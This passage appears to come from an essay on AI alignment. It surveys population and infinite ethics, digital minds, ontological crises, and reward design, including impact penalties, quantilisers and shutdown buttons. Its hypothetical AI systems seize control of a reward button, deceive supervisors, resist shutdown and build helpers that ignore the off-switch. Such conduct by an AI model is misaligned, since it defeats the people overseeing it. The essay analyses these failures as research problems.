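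Dropping the total rule isn't enough to avoid the conclusion, because another argument leads to it in small steps. Suppose there are 10 billion people at 80, and 10 billion others are added at 10 without affecting anyone who already exists. The extra people have lives worth living, so it is hard to see how adding them makes things worse. A population of 20 billion people all at 50 seems better than this one, because it is more equal and its average is 50 rather than 45. If so, and if any two populations can be compared, 20 billion people at 50 are better than 10 billion at 80. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, repeating these steps eventually leads to an enormous population with a very low quality of life.

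The average rule avoids this, but it can rank adding miserable lives above adding good ones. If 10 billion people are at 80, adding a billion people at 60 lowers the average to 78.2, while adding 100 million people at −10 lowers it only to 79.1.

Critical-level rules, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes them, subtract a constant from each person's welfare before adding up the results. With a constant of 10, the smaller population in the table scores 700 billion and the larger one −9,000 billion. The rule therefore ranks creating a trillion people with lives worth living below creating a billion people in torment at −100, who score −110 billion.

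According to the online guide *Population Ethics*, variable-value theories work like the total rule for small populations and the average rule for large ones. The simplest version, proposed by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that rises more slowly as the population grows. Whether it is good to create somebody then depends on how many other people exist, even people in a distant galaxy who will never meet that person.

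Person-affecting views deny that a person's future happiness is itself a reason to create them. This is difficult to express in a utility function. If creating someone with a welfare level of 80 is exactly as good as creating nobody, and so is creating someone with a level of 1, the function must give all three outcomes the same number. But almost everyone would say that a person who is going to exist is better off at 80 than at 1.

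A defender of the total rule can accept the repugnant conclusion and say that people have poor intuitions about very large numbers. But every response gives up something plausible, and a new theory would have to as well. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, notes that philosophers have proved, in impossibility theorems, that no theory of population ethics can satisfy all of several principles that seem obvious.

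Crooked Timber's *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023) objects that Parfit's arguments rely on intuitions about situations that couldn't arise in any real political community. That gives a government good reason not to worry about such situations. The objection is less reassuring for the designers of a sovereign, because a machine that could create minds with few resources might have to choose between the two populations in the table.

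### Infinitely many lives

The universe may contain infinitely many people. Suppose each has a welfare of 1, so total welfare is infinite. If a machine raises the welfare of a thousand villagers by 10 each, it adds 10,000, but the total is still infinite. The total would also be infinite if the machine tortured the villagers instead. Every option gets the same score, so the machine has no reason to choose one over another, a problem that *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2022) discusses under the name "infinitarian paralysis". If infinitely many people also have bad lives, the sum becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

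Bostrom examined several repairs in his paper *Infinite Ethics*. One uses hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers so that adding 10,000 to an infinite number makes it larger. With these numbers, helping the villagers raises the score. But somebody must choose how to assign them to worlds, and that choice can decide which of two worlds ranks higher.

According to *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* (2018), the most prominent repair is expansionism, which compares two worlds inside a growing region of space and time. If one world gets ahead and stays ahead as the region grows, that world is better. Helping the villagers passes this test because the improved world is 10,000 ahead in every region that includes them.

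Expansionism makes people's positions matter, however. If happy people with welfare 1 alternate with suffering people with welfare −1 along an endless line, the welfare in any stretch adds up to about zero. Because there are infinitely many people of both kinds, they could rearrange themselves into a repeating pattern of two happy people followed by one suffering person. The total would then keep growing along the line, and expansionism would rank the new arrangement higher, although nobody's welfare had changed.

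Discounting keeps totals over time from becoming infinite by giving later welfare less weight. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, a constant welfare of 1 per year adds up to only 100, even if it continues forever. But welfare a thousand years from now counts only 0.99^1000, or about 1/23,000, as much as the same welfare today. A machine using this rule would let 20,000 people die in a thousand years to save one person now. Discounting by date also fails if infinitely many people are alive at once. The function would then have to discount by distance too, so people would matter less because they lived far away.

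Another approach is to count only what the machine can affect. Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that many ways of extending the total rule to infinite worlds let us reason as if only the part of the universe we can affect existed, provided that part is finite. This might seem to solve the problem for a sovereign, since Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that it could affect only 20 billion galaxies.

A machine that maximises expected utility takes even unlikely possibilities into account. If it assigns a one-in-a-trillion probability to a theory of physics in which it could create infinitely many happy lives, that possibility has infinite expected value and outweighs every finite benefit. Tarsney and Wilkinson regard such cases as unresolved. Carlsmith's overview *On infinite ethics* adds that impossibility results force us to give up some plausible principles in infinite cases, and that many proposals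 leave a large share of choices unranked. The programmers could cap the function so that no outcome has infinite value, but they would have to decide where to put the cap.

### Which minds count

A function that adds up or averages welfare needs a rule for whose welfare to include. Existing people clearly count, but they disagree about how much animals matter. A powerful AI could also create digital minds, copy them and alter human beings. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

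A small change in how much a digital mind counts can reverse the ranking of two futures. Suppose the first contains 10 billion humans at 80. The second contains 5 billion humans at 80 and 100 trillion digital minds at 1. If each digital mind counts for a fraction *w* of a human, the totals are

first future: 800 billion

second future: 400 billion + *w* × 100,000 billion.

The two futures score the same when *w* is 0.004. At 0.003 the first scores higher, 800 billion to 700 billion, and at 0.005 the second scores higher, 900 billion to 800 billion. Almost nobody has an opinion precise enough to choose between these values of *w*.

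Programmers who are unsure whether digital minds can feel anything might multiply the minds' welfare by the probability that they can. But any probability above 0.4 per cent would favour the second future here, so even a team that was 99 per cent sure the machines felt nothing would give up half of the humans for them.

Copies raise another difficulty. If all 100 trillion minds are running the same thousand programs and having the same experiences, somebody might count each repeated experience only once, so the digital minds would add only 1,000 to the total. The function would also have to specify how different two experiences must be to count separately. If it required too little difference, a machine could multiply the total by changing trivial details, such as the colour of a wall.

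Humans might also change gradually. Suppose someone replaces parts of her brain with electronic ones over many years, and each replacement seems harmless. If the function protects only biological humans, she loses its protection at some point. If it protects anything that develops from a human, it may eventually protect something that no longer shares any human interests.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that giving digital minds too few rights or too many could be disastrous. If people own digital minds and use them like other software, those minds may live much worse lives than they could have had. If digital minds get full voting rights and multiply faster than humans, they could soon control society, which would be a great loss on views that give special importance to human values. A better policy might avoid both outcomes, but a designer who writes the function in advance has to choose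 a policy before meeting any of the minds it affects.

### When the machine's picture of the world changes

A goal that people understand perfectly can still lose its meaning when a machine learns more physics. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the model of the world that a machine uses to make predictions its "ontology". If programmers define a goal using the objects or states in one ontology and the machine adopts another, the goal may no longer be well defined, a problem De Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

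A machine built to make as much diamond as possible might start with a model that treats atoms as basic objects, each with a label such as "carbon" or "iron". Its programmers therefore write a reward that counts carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Later the machine switches to a model of protons, neutrons and electrons because it predicts events better. The new model has no "carbon" label, so if the reward still depends on that label, every future gets a score of zero.

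The programmers could prevent this by defining carbon as an atom with six protons. But when the machine adopts quantum mechanics, its basic description of the world no longer contains separate atoms with definite positions, so the programmers would have to say which quantum states count as diamond. They could do this because humans already know quantum mechanics, but they couldn't do it for a theory that only the machine has discovered.

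De Blanc describes a related case in which a machine keeps a region at a certain temperature, and its programmers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. He also considers defining goals by the machine's sensor readings, since its sensors stay the same when its theory changes, but he rejects this because the readings are only a proxy.

He proposes translating the goal automatically. For each state in the new model, his method finds a probability distribution over states in the old one, chosen so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities.

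He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs was roughly as follows.

| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model |
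|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right end gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect. If the original goal had been to stand on square 2, however, the new square 2 would get 1 and square 3 would get about 0.5. The 0.5 comes from the way the method matches the two models, not from anyone deciding that square 3 is half as good.

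The corridor is an easy case because the two models are nearly the same and the agent can recognise the right end in both. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The paper is stronger evidence that the problem needs a solution than that this method would work for a sovereign.

Humans also go through ontological crises, as he notes, and they often cope. People who learn that a table is mostly empty space go on using tables as before. They seem to have more trouble with ideas such as personal identity. If a machine scanned a man's brain, destroyed his body and built an exact copy elsewhere, a physical description of every particle involved would not settle whether the man had died. Someone writing a reward that penalises deaths would have to decide whether to count this as one.

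### How narrow the target is

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how many possible futures would come close to the best one if nobody made a serious effort to bring it about. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future, or "eutopia", has at least 90 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least half.

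Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by comparing gambles, with extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1. A future is mostly great if having it for certain is at least as good as a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction. Many people would refuse that coin toss if they could have what the essay calls common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace, with almost no suffering among animals or digital beings. Moorhouse and MacAskill still think such a world might fall far short of the best.

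The value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, so a very low score on one factor can make the whole future worth little. In one model, each factor is independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth only 0.034, compared with 0.48 for one at the 99.9th percentile. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures are worth at least 0.24, half the value at the 99.9th percentile. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth is worth only 0.033, although its average score is 0.73.

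Much of this result comes from assuming that the factors are independent, but a society that reasons carefully about freedom may also reason carefully about animals. If all five factors always had the same score, the average future would be worth about 0.17, and about 13 per cent of futures would be worth at least half as much as one at the 99.9th percentile. That share is still fairly small, but it is nearly nine times as large as the share when the factors are independent. The model also assumes that the factors multiply, so one low score reduces a future's value far more than it would if they were added.

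Moorhouse and MacAskill's other argument starts from what they call linear views, on which twice as many resources used in the best way produce twice as much value. On these views, a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. Using all the galaxies wouldn't be enough by itself, because the best use of matter and energy might produce far more value than almost any other. A sovereign with a linear function would therefore need to identify that use almost exactly.

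### Values that modest resources can satisfy

Most people don't seem to have linear values. They want good lives for themselves, their families and perhaps everyone else, and would see little difference between a billion flourishing galaxies and two billion. If human values level off like this, a function that represents them should too. A sovereign could then satisfy it with a small share of the universe, without finding the best possible use of every atom. Carlsmith calls such values saturating and asks whether developers could also give them to an AI.

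The essay replies that most views with an upper limit are still demanding. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution may be so small that the function is practically a straight line over that range. To be less demanding, a view would have to apply the limit to the difference humanity makes and set it low enough for humanity to approach.

The function must also combine good and bad things. Suppose it gives *x* units of something a value of *x*/(*x* + 1), which never exceeds 1. One future has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another has 5 units of good and none of bad. If the function applies this formula to good and bad separately and then subtracts, the first future is worth 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 and the second 5/6 = 0.83. If it subtracts first and then applies the formula, the first is worth 9/10 = 0.90 and the second is still worth 0.83.

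Counting goods and bads separately makes small amounts of suffering very important in a large universe. If one solar system of happy people gets halfway to the upper limit, one solar system of misery gets halfway to the lower one. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* calculates that a future could then fail to be mostly great if people used as little as one part in 10²² of its resources for something bad. Subtracting bads from goods first gives small amounts of suffering less weight. Strangely, though, a million galaxies of happiness and a million of misery would then cancel out, and adding one happy solar system would make the whole future mostly great.

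These objections seem weaker against a function meant to represent what people value. Most people have never considered a million galaxies of misery, and their preference for a safe and happy world over a gamble on a perfect one is direct evidence of their values. A future can also be very good while falling far short of the best. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against thinking of a future as barren because it has only a tiny fraction of the best possible value. A function based on values that level off can therefore be much less precise about the best use of distant galaxies. It must still define who can suffer, because a sovereign that fails to recognise some minds could fill those galaxies with misery.

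### Leaving the questions open

The designers could also leave these questions to people who know more. Joshua Stein's review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* describes MacAskill's view that we shouldn't lock in our values for later generations, who will probably have better judgement. Coherent extrapolated volition similarly leaves the answers to people's improved judgement. An AI following this approach would prevent extinction and permanent tyranny, and leave most of the universe alone while people considered these questions.

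A narrow target is less worrying if people can aim at it later. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. But engineers could learn from crashes, whereas a civilisation with the wrong theory of population ethics might never notice its mistake. The delay itself would probably do little harm, because the expansion of the universe would carry only a tiny share of galaxies out of reach over a thousand years.

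An AI that keeps options open still needs to know which options matter, because every action closes some of them. Building a house on a field, for example, removes the option of leaving it empty. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the first settlers of space could take nearly all the resources that will ever be available, so a rule that lets everyone do as they like might decide the future by default. Banning settlement for a few centuries would prevent this, but it would require an AI or a government strong enough to enforce the ban and willing to give up that power afterwards.

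Some choices can't wait for philosophers to agree. If companies run billions of digital minds while philosophers are still discussing whether such minds can suffer, those companies are already acting on an answer. A ban on creating digital minds would avoid the risk of mistreating them, but it would also need a rule for which programs count as minds.

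## What has to be specified to get a strawberry onto a plate

The fifth premise is that a bounded task avoids most of these difficulties. Putting a strawberry on a plate doesn't require a theory of population ethics. But instructions for a very capable machine would still have to specify what counts as a strawberry on the plate, which ways of getting one there are unacceptable, and when to stop. People already know all of this when they fetch a strawberry for a friend, so it is easy to overlook how much of it a program would have to contain.

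### Telling a machine what a strawberry is

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Goal-concept identification*, describes the narrowest part of the problem as getting an AI to pursue what people mean, in this case an edible strawberry and not a plastic or poisonous one. He leaves aside whether the machine mugs someone to get it, what side effects it causes, and how philosophers would define the word. He says people have a good enough idea of what a strawberry is, as long as nobody is trying to fool them. But a machine that searches hard for anything that passes as a strawberry may fool them even if nobody planned it.

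Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* considers teaching the concept by example. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of the AI's webcam, some of them strawberries and some not. Another person watches and presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The AI works out its goal from these labels. Later it chooses the objects itself, perhaps with more feedback from the observer. Each label comes at the end of a chain of causes:

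strawberry farm → strawberry → somebody carries it to the pedestal → strawberry on the pedestal → observer sees it → observer decides it is a strawberry → observer presses the button

The programmers want the AI to aim for a strawberry on the pedestal, but the labels record only whether the observer pressed the button. "Things from strawberry farms", "things the observer takes for strawberries" and "whatever presses the button" would all fit the labels fairly well.

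Once the AI understands the whole chain from strawberry to button press, "whatever presses the button" fits the labels best. In Arbital's example, the observer slips on a banana peel and presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Neither strawberries nor the observer's beliefs can explain that label. A concept near the end of the chain fits both the usual cases, where a real strawberry leads to a press, and later accidents that concepts near the start can't explain.

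Suppose the training set has 1,000 objects. The observer mistakes six wax strawberries for real ones, and her hand slips in four other cases.

| What the machine takes its goal to be | Labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| A strawberry on the pedestal | 990 |
| Something the observer takes for a strawberry | 996 |
| Whatever presses the button | 1,000 |

A machine with the second goal could make a convincing plastic strawberry, and one with the third could build a small robot to press the button. Both would pass any test that relies on the button. The programmers could add a supervisor who can overrule the observer, but the machine could deceive or bypass the supervisor too.

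The table leaves out simplicity, which many learning methods also favour. Recording one exception among 1,000 labels takes about 10 bits, so the plain strawberry concept needs about 100 extra bits to cover the ten exceptions. Describing the observer's psychology from scratch would take far more, so a learner looking for the shortest overall description should choose the strawberry concept. But an advanced machine would probably have a model of the observer already, and a short reference to that model might take fewer than 100 bits. The machine could therefore learn the right goal early in its development and switch to the wrong one once it understood people. Arbital warns that the problem may not appear until the machine is highly intelligent, after earlier versions have passed their tests.

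### Narrow concepts and questions

One proposed remedy is to have the machine learn a conservative concept, a fairly simple one that includes as few things as possible. In Arbital's example, 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits, but "all primes between 3 and 19" also fits and is more conservative, because it includes only seven numbers. A machine that had seen 20 good burritos would make a 21st very much like them, so nobody would need to show it a poisonous burrito to rule out poison. The same idea can limit the machine's plans. If every strawberry in training came from one supermarket, the machine would go back there and buy the same brand.

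This doesn't help with the six wax strawberries, which the observer labelled as real. The machine also needs to know which similarities matter, the difficulty Petersen raised about paperclips. A commenter on Arbital's page adds that a machine limited to close copies would be at a disadvantage against one without that limit. He would prefer the machine to consider everything "burrito" might mean and make the object most likely to be one. A reply there points out that if the good examples were fresh and the bad ones stale, the machine might make something far fresher than any real burrito. It might also make a weird object whose appearance made people absolutely certain it was a burrito.

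Another remedy is for the machine to ask people which concept they mean when it detects that several simple ones fit the data. Suppose all the photographs of camouflaged tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of empty forests on cloudy days. The machine might have learned to recognise tanks, sunshine or bright pixels, which are the simplest of the three.

The strawberry machine would have to put its question in words, or describe an object in detail and ask whether it counted, because trying out an example could give the wrong answer. If the machine puts a plastic strawberry on the pedestal and the observer presses the button, the result supports a concept that includes plastic strawberries. If the machine presses the button itself, the result supports "whatever presses the button". Asking in words avoids this, but the person answering has to understand the description well enough to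 spot what is wrong with it.

The programmers could also require the machine to connect the object to the label without using its model of the observer. Arbital warns that a very intelligent machine might then find properties of the object so complicated that they amount to a hidden model of the observer. "Having a shape that people recognise as a strawberry" is formally a property of an object, but it depends on human psychology. Arbital suggests not letting the concept become more complicated once the machine has learned it well enough. It also proposes testing such methods in a toy world where the labeller makes regular mistakes and the machine can reach the button. Arbital reports no experiments on these research proposals.

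### Filling a cauldron

A machine that knows exactly what a strawberry is could still get one in a terrible way. MIRI's researchers illustrate this with a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps filling it until the workshop floods. In the lecture slides *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky gives the broom a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. He compares this with a human's utility function, which also subtracts 10 if the workshop floods, subtracts 1,000 if someone gets killed, adds 0.2 if the result is funny, and has many more terms.

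The broom's function never exceeds 1 and gives no extra points for extra buckets, but a machine that maximises expected utility will still make a full cauldron as probable as it can. Raising the probability from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent adds 0.0009 to expected utility. Under the human function, this gain is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a flood by less than about 9 in 100,000, or the chance of a death by less than about 9 in 10 million. The broom's function gives no weight to either, so the broom would accept any number of floods and deaths to get it. The broom might keep pouring in case the cauldron leaks, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

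A person is finished once the strawberry is on the plate, but a machine with the same kind of function for the strawberry can always make success slightly more certain. It might buy spares, guard the plate and install more cameras to check that the fruit was still there. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because once off it could do less to keep the strawberry on the plate.

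Penalties for floods, deaths and theft wouldn't cover every harm, so researchers have looked for restrictions that don't require a list of everything people care about.

### Thresholds, impact penalties and boundaries

The simplest restriction is a stopping threshold. The machine accepts any plan with at least a 99 per cent chance of filling the cauldron, so it doesn't need to raise that chance from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. But a plan that floods the town also passes if it has a 99.99 per cent chance of filling the cauldron. Arbital points out that the machine could even rewrite itself to maximise expected utility, since that would meet the threshold too. The result depends on which acceptable plan the machine finds first, which the threshold doesn't determine.

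A low-impact machine tries to complete its task while changing as little else as possible. Yudkowsky's slides subtract a penalty from the broom's score:

*U* = 1 − Impact, if the cauldron is full

*U* = 0 − Impact, if the cauldron is empty.

The hope is that a big change is easier to define than a bad one. Whether a change is bad depends on nearly everything people value, but a machine that avoids all big changes also avoids the big bad ones. Suppose finishing the task earns 1 point, and a plan's impact is subtracted from its score. If carrying a few buckets has an impact of 0.1 and flooding the town has an impact of 5, the careful plan scores about 0.9, doing nothing scores 0 and the flood scores −4. The machine therefore carries the buckets without anyone having to write a rule about floods.

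The scale of the penalty matters. If the designers multiply every impact by 20, the careful plan scores −1 and the machine does nothing. If they divide every impact by 100, the penalty for the flood is only 0.05, and the machine would choose the flood if doing so raised the chance of a full cauldron by about five percentage points.

The designers also have to define impact. A useful measure would have to count flipping a switch that could cut the power to a hospital as a bigger change than carrying a bucket, even though carrying the bucket moves trillions of air molecules. Ranking the two this way requires some of the knowledge about human values that the designers hoped to leave out.

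Arbital lists several ways a machine could keep its impact low and still do harm. It might freeze everything within reach so that nothing changes, or alter people's brains so that they don't notice what it has done. It might also cancel the benefits of its own work. For example, if Mickey wants the water for washing the floor, the broom might stop him from using it, because a clean floor would be a further change.

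Another proposal uses a geographical boundary. The machine's utility function gives a negative value to anything consequential that crosses the boundary, except the item ordered. If the machine works in a sealed kitchen with nobody inside, it might need to know very little about people. But heat, sound and radio waves cross the boundary all the time, so the designers would have to define "consequential". The strawberry could also carry a poison or a disease out of the kitchen, so they would still have to specify what a good strawberry is. They would also need to supply fruit or seeds beforehand, because the machine couldn't obtain them without affecting the outside world.

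### Choosing among ordinary plans

The machine may also weaken the impact penalty by searching for loopholes in the definition of impact to make the penalty as small as possible. Mild optimisation means pursuing a goal well enough without searching for the most extreme way to score on it. In Arbital's example, a mild optimiser asked to paint one car pink would finish the car, keep its other effects fairly small and stop. It must also be unwilling to build another machine that optimises harder.

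The AI researcher Jessica Taylor designed the quantiliser to do this. It starts with a base distribution *P*, which gives the probability of each plan in some ordinary pattern of behaviour, such as what people do when they run errands. The machine ranks the plans by expected utility and keeps the best ones, up to a share *q* of the total probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to *P*. A plan *x* in the best share therefore has probability *P*(*x*)/*q*, and a plan outside it has probability zero. If *Q* is the machine's distribution, then for every plan

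*Q*(*x*) ≤ *P*(*x*)/*q*.

Adding this up over all disastrous plans shows that the chance of disaster rises by a factor of at most 1/*q*. If *q* is 1 per cent and one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous, the chance of disaster is at most 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. With a million equally likely plans, the machine would keep the best 10,000, and in the worst case the disastrous plan would be one of them.

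*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The choice is very likely safe, even though nobody has checked the apples.

The cauldron function produces many ties, because every plan that is certain to fill the cauldron scores 1. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formula that shares the probability among tied plans in proportion to *P*. If 3 per cent of ordinary plans are certain to succeed and *q* is 1 per cent, the machine chooses among all of those plans. Each becomes about 33 times as likely as before, so the chance of disaster is at most one in 30,000.

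How useful the method is depends on how often ordinary behaviour succeeds. Suppose a share *s* of ordinary plans complete the task and the machine can tell which ones. It always succeeds if *q* is no larger than *s*, and otherwise succeeds with probability *s*/*q*. To be reliable it therefore needs a *q* of at most *s*, and the best guarantee it can then offer is

chance of disaster ≤ ordinary chance of disaster / ordinary chance of success.

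This is fine for buying a strawberry, since ordinary errands often succeed and rarely end in disaster. If only one plan in a million succeeded and one in a million was disastrous, the limit would be 1, which is no protection. A quantiliser based on human behaviour would be little help with Yudkowsky's harder challenge of duplicating a strawberry, because nothing people ordinarily do duplicates one.

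The limit also applies to only one choice. A machine that ran 10,000 errands, each with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one. If it quantilised each step of a ten-step plan separately at 1 per cent, the factor of 100 would apply ten times. The base distribution should therefore cover whole plans, but it is much easier to record how often people take single steps than how often they follow each possible plan.

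*Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted base distribution would come from. Records of human behaviour are an obvious source, but an action that is harmless when one person does it may be dangerous when a fast machine does. The designers also have to choose *q*. If a death subtracts 1,000 from the score, as in Yudkowsky's human function, a one in 10,000 chance of a death subtracts 0.1 on average, a tenth of the value of a full cauldron. Reducing *q* to 0.1 per cent could raise this expected loss to 1, the whole value of the task. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applies quantilisation to machines whose reward signal is sometimes wrong, also relies on designers to supply a threshold. It does not settle when a machine could adjust the threshold itself.

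Google DeepMind's report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that limiting the amount of optimisation would probably not be worth the lost performance, which it expects to be significant because the limit restricts all of the system's planning, including the useful part. The report also discusses limiting how far ahead a system plans. In experiments it cites, Farquhar and colleagues trained language-model agents on short-term results together with approval of their actions. This prevented some cases of multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to score well in an unintended way. Fetching a strawberry doesn't take long, so a short planning horizon might not reduce performance much.

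Testing is also difficult because some failures appear only under strong optimisation. *Embedded Agency* orders four kinds of failure roughly by how much optimisation it takes to produce them. In the last kind, adversarial failure, an agent exploits the gap between the proxy and the real goal, and that agent is possibly a product of the system's own search. Such an agent may not appear until the search is powerful, and it may not start manipulating until the tests are over, so a safe result with a weaker machine is limited evidence that a stronger one is safe.

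### Stopping when someone presses a button

People could also stop the machine themselves, if it didn't interfere. Suppose its designers give it one utility function for filling the cauldron and another for shutting down, with a button that switches between them. If the machine expects a utility of 0.99 from filling the cauldron and 1 from shutting down, it has a reason to get the button pressed. If it expects only 0.5 from shutting down, it has a reason to keep people from pressing the button.

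The designers could adjust the numbers so that the machine expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed. It would then have no reason to press the button or to protect it, but also no reason to keep it working. It would plan as if nobody would ever press the button, so it might delete the button's code as useless or build helpers that ignore it.

The machine may also have started something that continues without it. In Arbital's example, an AI is building nanomachines, and the abort button has to switch off the nanomachines as well as the AI. Arbital suggests limiting the AI to plans that it can quickly turn into low-impact ones at any point. This would cover the nanomachines, but it depends on a good measure of impact.

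### A robot stacking bricks

Researchers have often written rewards by hand for tasks about as small as putting a strawberry on a plate. Their machines were too weak to do much harm, but the researchers' mistakes show which parts of a small objective people get wrong. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds.

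The goal was easy to state as a reward of 1 when the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise. The arm learned nothing from this because random movements almost never stacked the bricks. The researchers therefore added rewards for progress, such as 0.125 for getting the fingers close to the brick and 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 centimetres above the table. They assumed that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it.

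These extra rewards caused several failures. In one, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the researchers had measured the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and a point on one side can rise when the brick turns over. In another, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. The arm also sometimes held on to the brick forever, because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

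The researchers eventually got the arm to stack the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. They also found a way to train it using only the simple reward. A controller that could already do the task moved the arm to different points along successful attempts, and the learner continued from there.

Popov and colleagues trained their learner in a simulator that gave it the exact position of both bricks, an advantage the strawberry machine lacks. They note that a real robot might need extra equipment to locate the bricks. Their reward also didn't have to rule out theft or flooding, because the simulated arm wasn't capable of either.

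### How experts choose four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how well people write rewards when the task is simple and the correct answer is known. Their 30 participants, mostly doctoral students, came from four American research universities, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings.

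The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and it must go to the water to drink.

The participants only had to give a number to each combination of hunger and thirst. The table compares the correct reward with one that a participant submitted.

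| Agent's condition | Correct reward | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, but thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

Under the participant's reward, the agent does best by standing at the water and drinking for the whole episode, even though the numbers look sensible as a ranking of how pleasant each condition is. Drinking earns 0.3 on almost every step, or up to 60 in total. Walking to the food is risky, because if the food is nine steps away, the agent has only about a 39 per cent chance of arriving without becoming thirsty.

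Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners, so 53 per cent of the participants failed to specify the task correctly. Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent had judged how good each condition was in itself, while only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant warned against giving a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food, but submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for that condition.

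These mistakes had little to do with the complexity of human values, since the objective was a count of steps and every available algorithm could learn from the correct reward. Still, 97 per cent of participants added hints to help the agent learn, much as Popov and colleagues had added rewards for reaching and grasping. In both cases, the goal was easier to write than the reward people thought the machine needed.

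The participants also tended to fit their rewards to one algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is weaker evidence of bad design, because the researchers paid a bonus for how well each participant's own combination of reward and algorithm performed, not for a reward that worked with every algorithm. But in a separate experiment with 5,196 rewards, changing one setting of a single algorithm almost completely reshuffled their ranking. Testing a reward with one algorithm may therefore tell a designer little about how it works with another.

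The study covers one artificial task and its participants were mostly students, so the 53 per cent isn't an estimate of how often professional projects fail. But in a survey of 24 experts reported in the same paper, 92 per cent said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

### Reward-design methods from 2026

Bradley Knox, who co-wrote the study, has since worked on methods that replace some of this guesswork. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026), the designer starts with a description of a task and repeatedly asks why each objective matters. Someone planning a car journey might want to avoid traffic and roadworks because both take time. The designer then finds something measurable for each basic objective, such as minutes for time or sudden acceleration for collisions, and uses a map of causes and effects to remove measures that duplicate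 each other.

The last step is to ask people to compare invented outcomes, to find how much each measure should count. Suppose a passenger would pay somewhere between 0 and 100 cents to save a minute. Asking whether she would pay 50 halves the range, and ten questions that each halve it narrow it to about a tenth of a cent. Shi and Knox prove that a version of this method works efficiently with many measures if the reward is a weighted sum of them and the answers are consistent.

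They prove results about the method but report no experiments with it. The method also depends on choosing good measures. One of their examples is a passenger's satisfaction score, but a machine could raise that score without giving people what they want, as with the strawberry button. They suggest using several different measures, so that a machine could satisfy all of them only by doing roughly what people intended. Whether that works depends on how strongly the machine optimises and what the measures leave out.

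In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) test a method in which two language models discuss a task, one as the person who wants it done and the other as a facilitator, and write a short list of measurable features in code. The method then generates pairs of hypothetical outcomes, collects judgments of which outcome in each pair is better, and fits a weight to each feature. Nobody has to run the real system to collect examples, which matters when bad examples would be dangerous.

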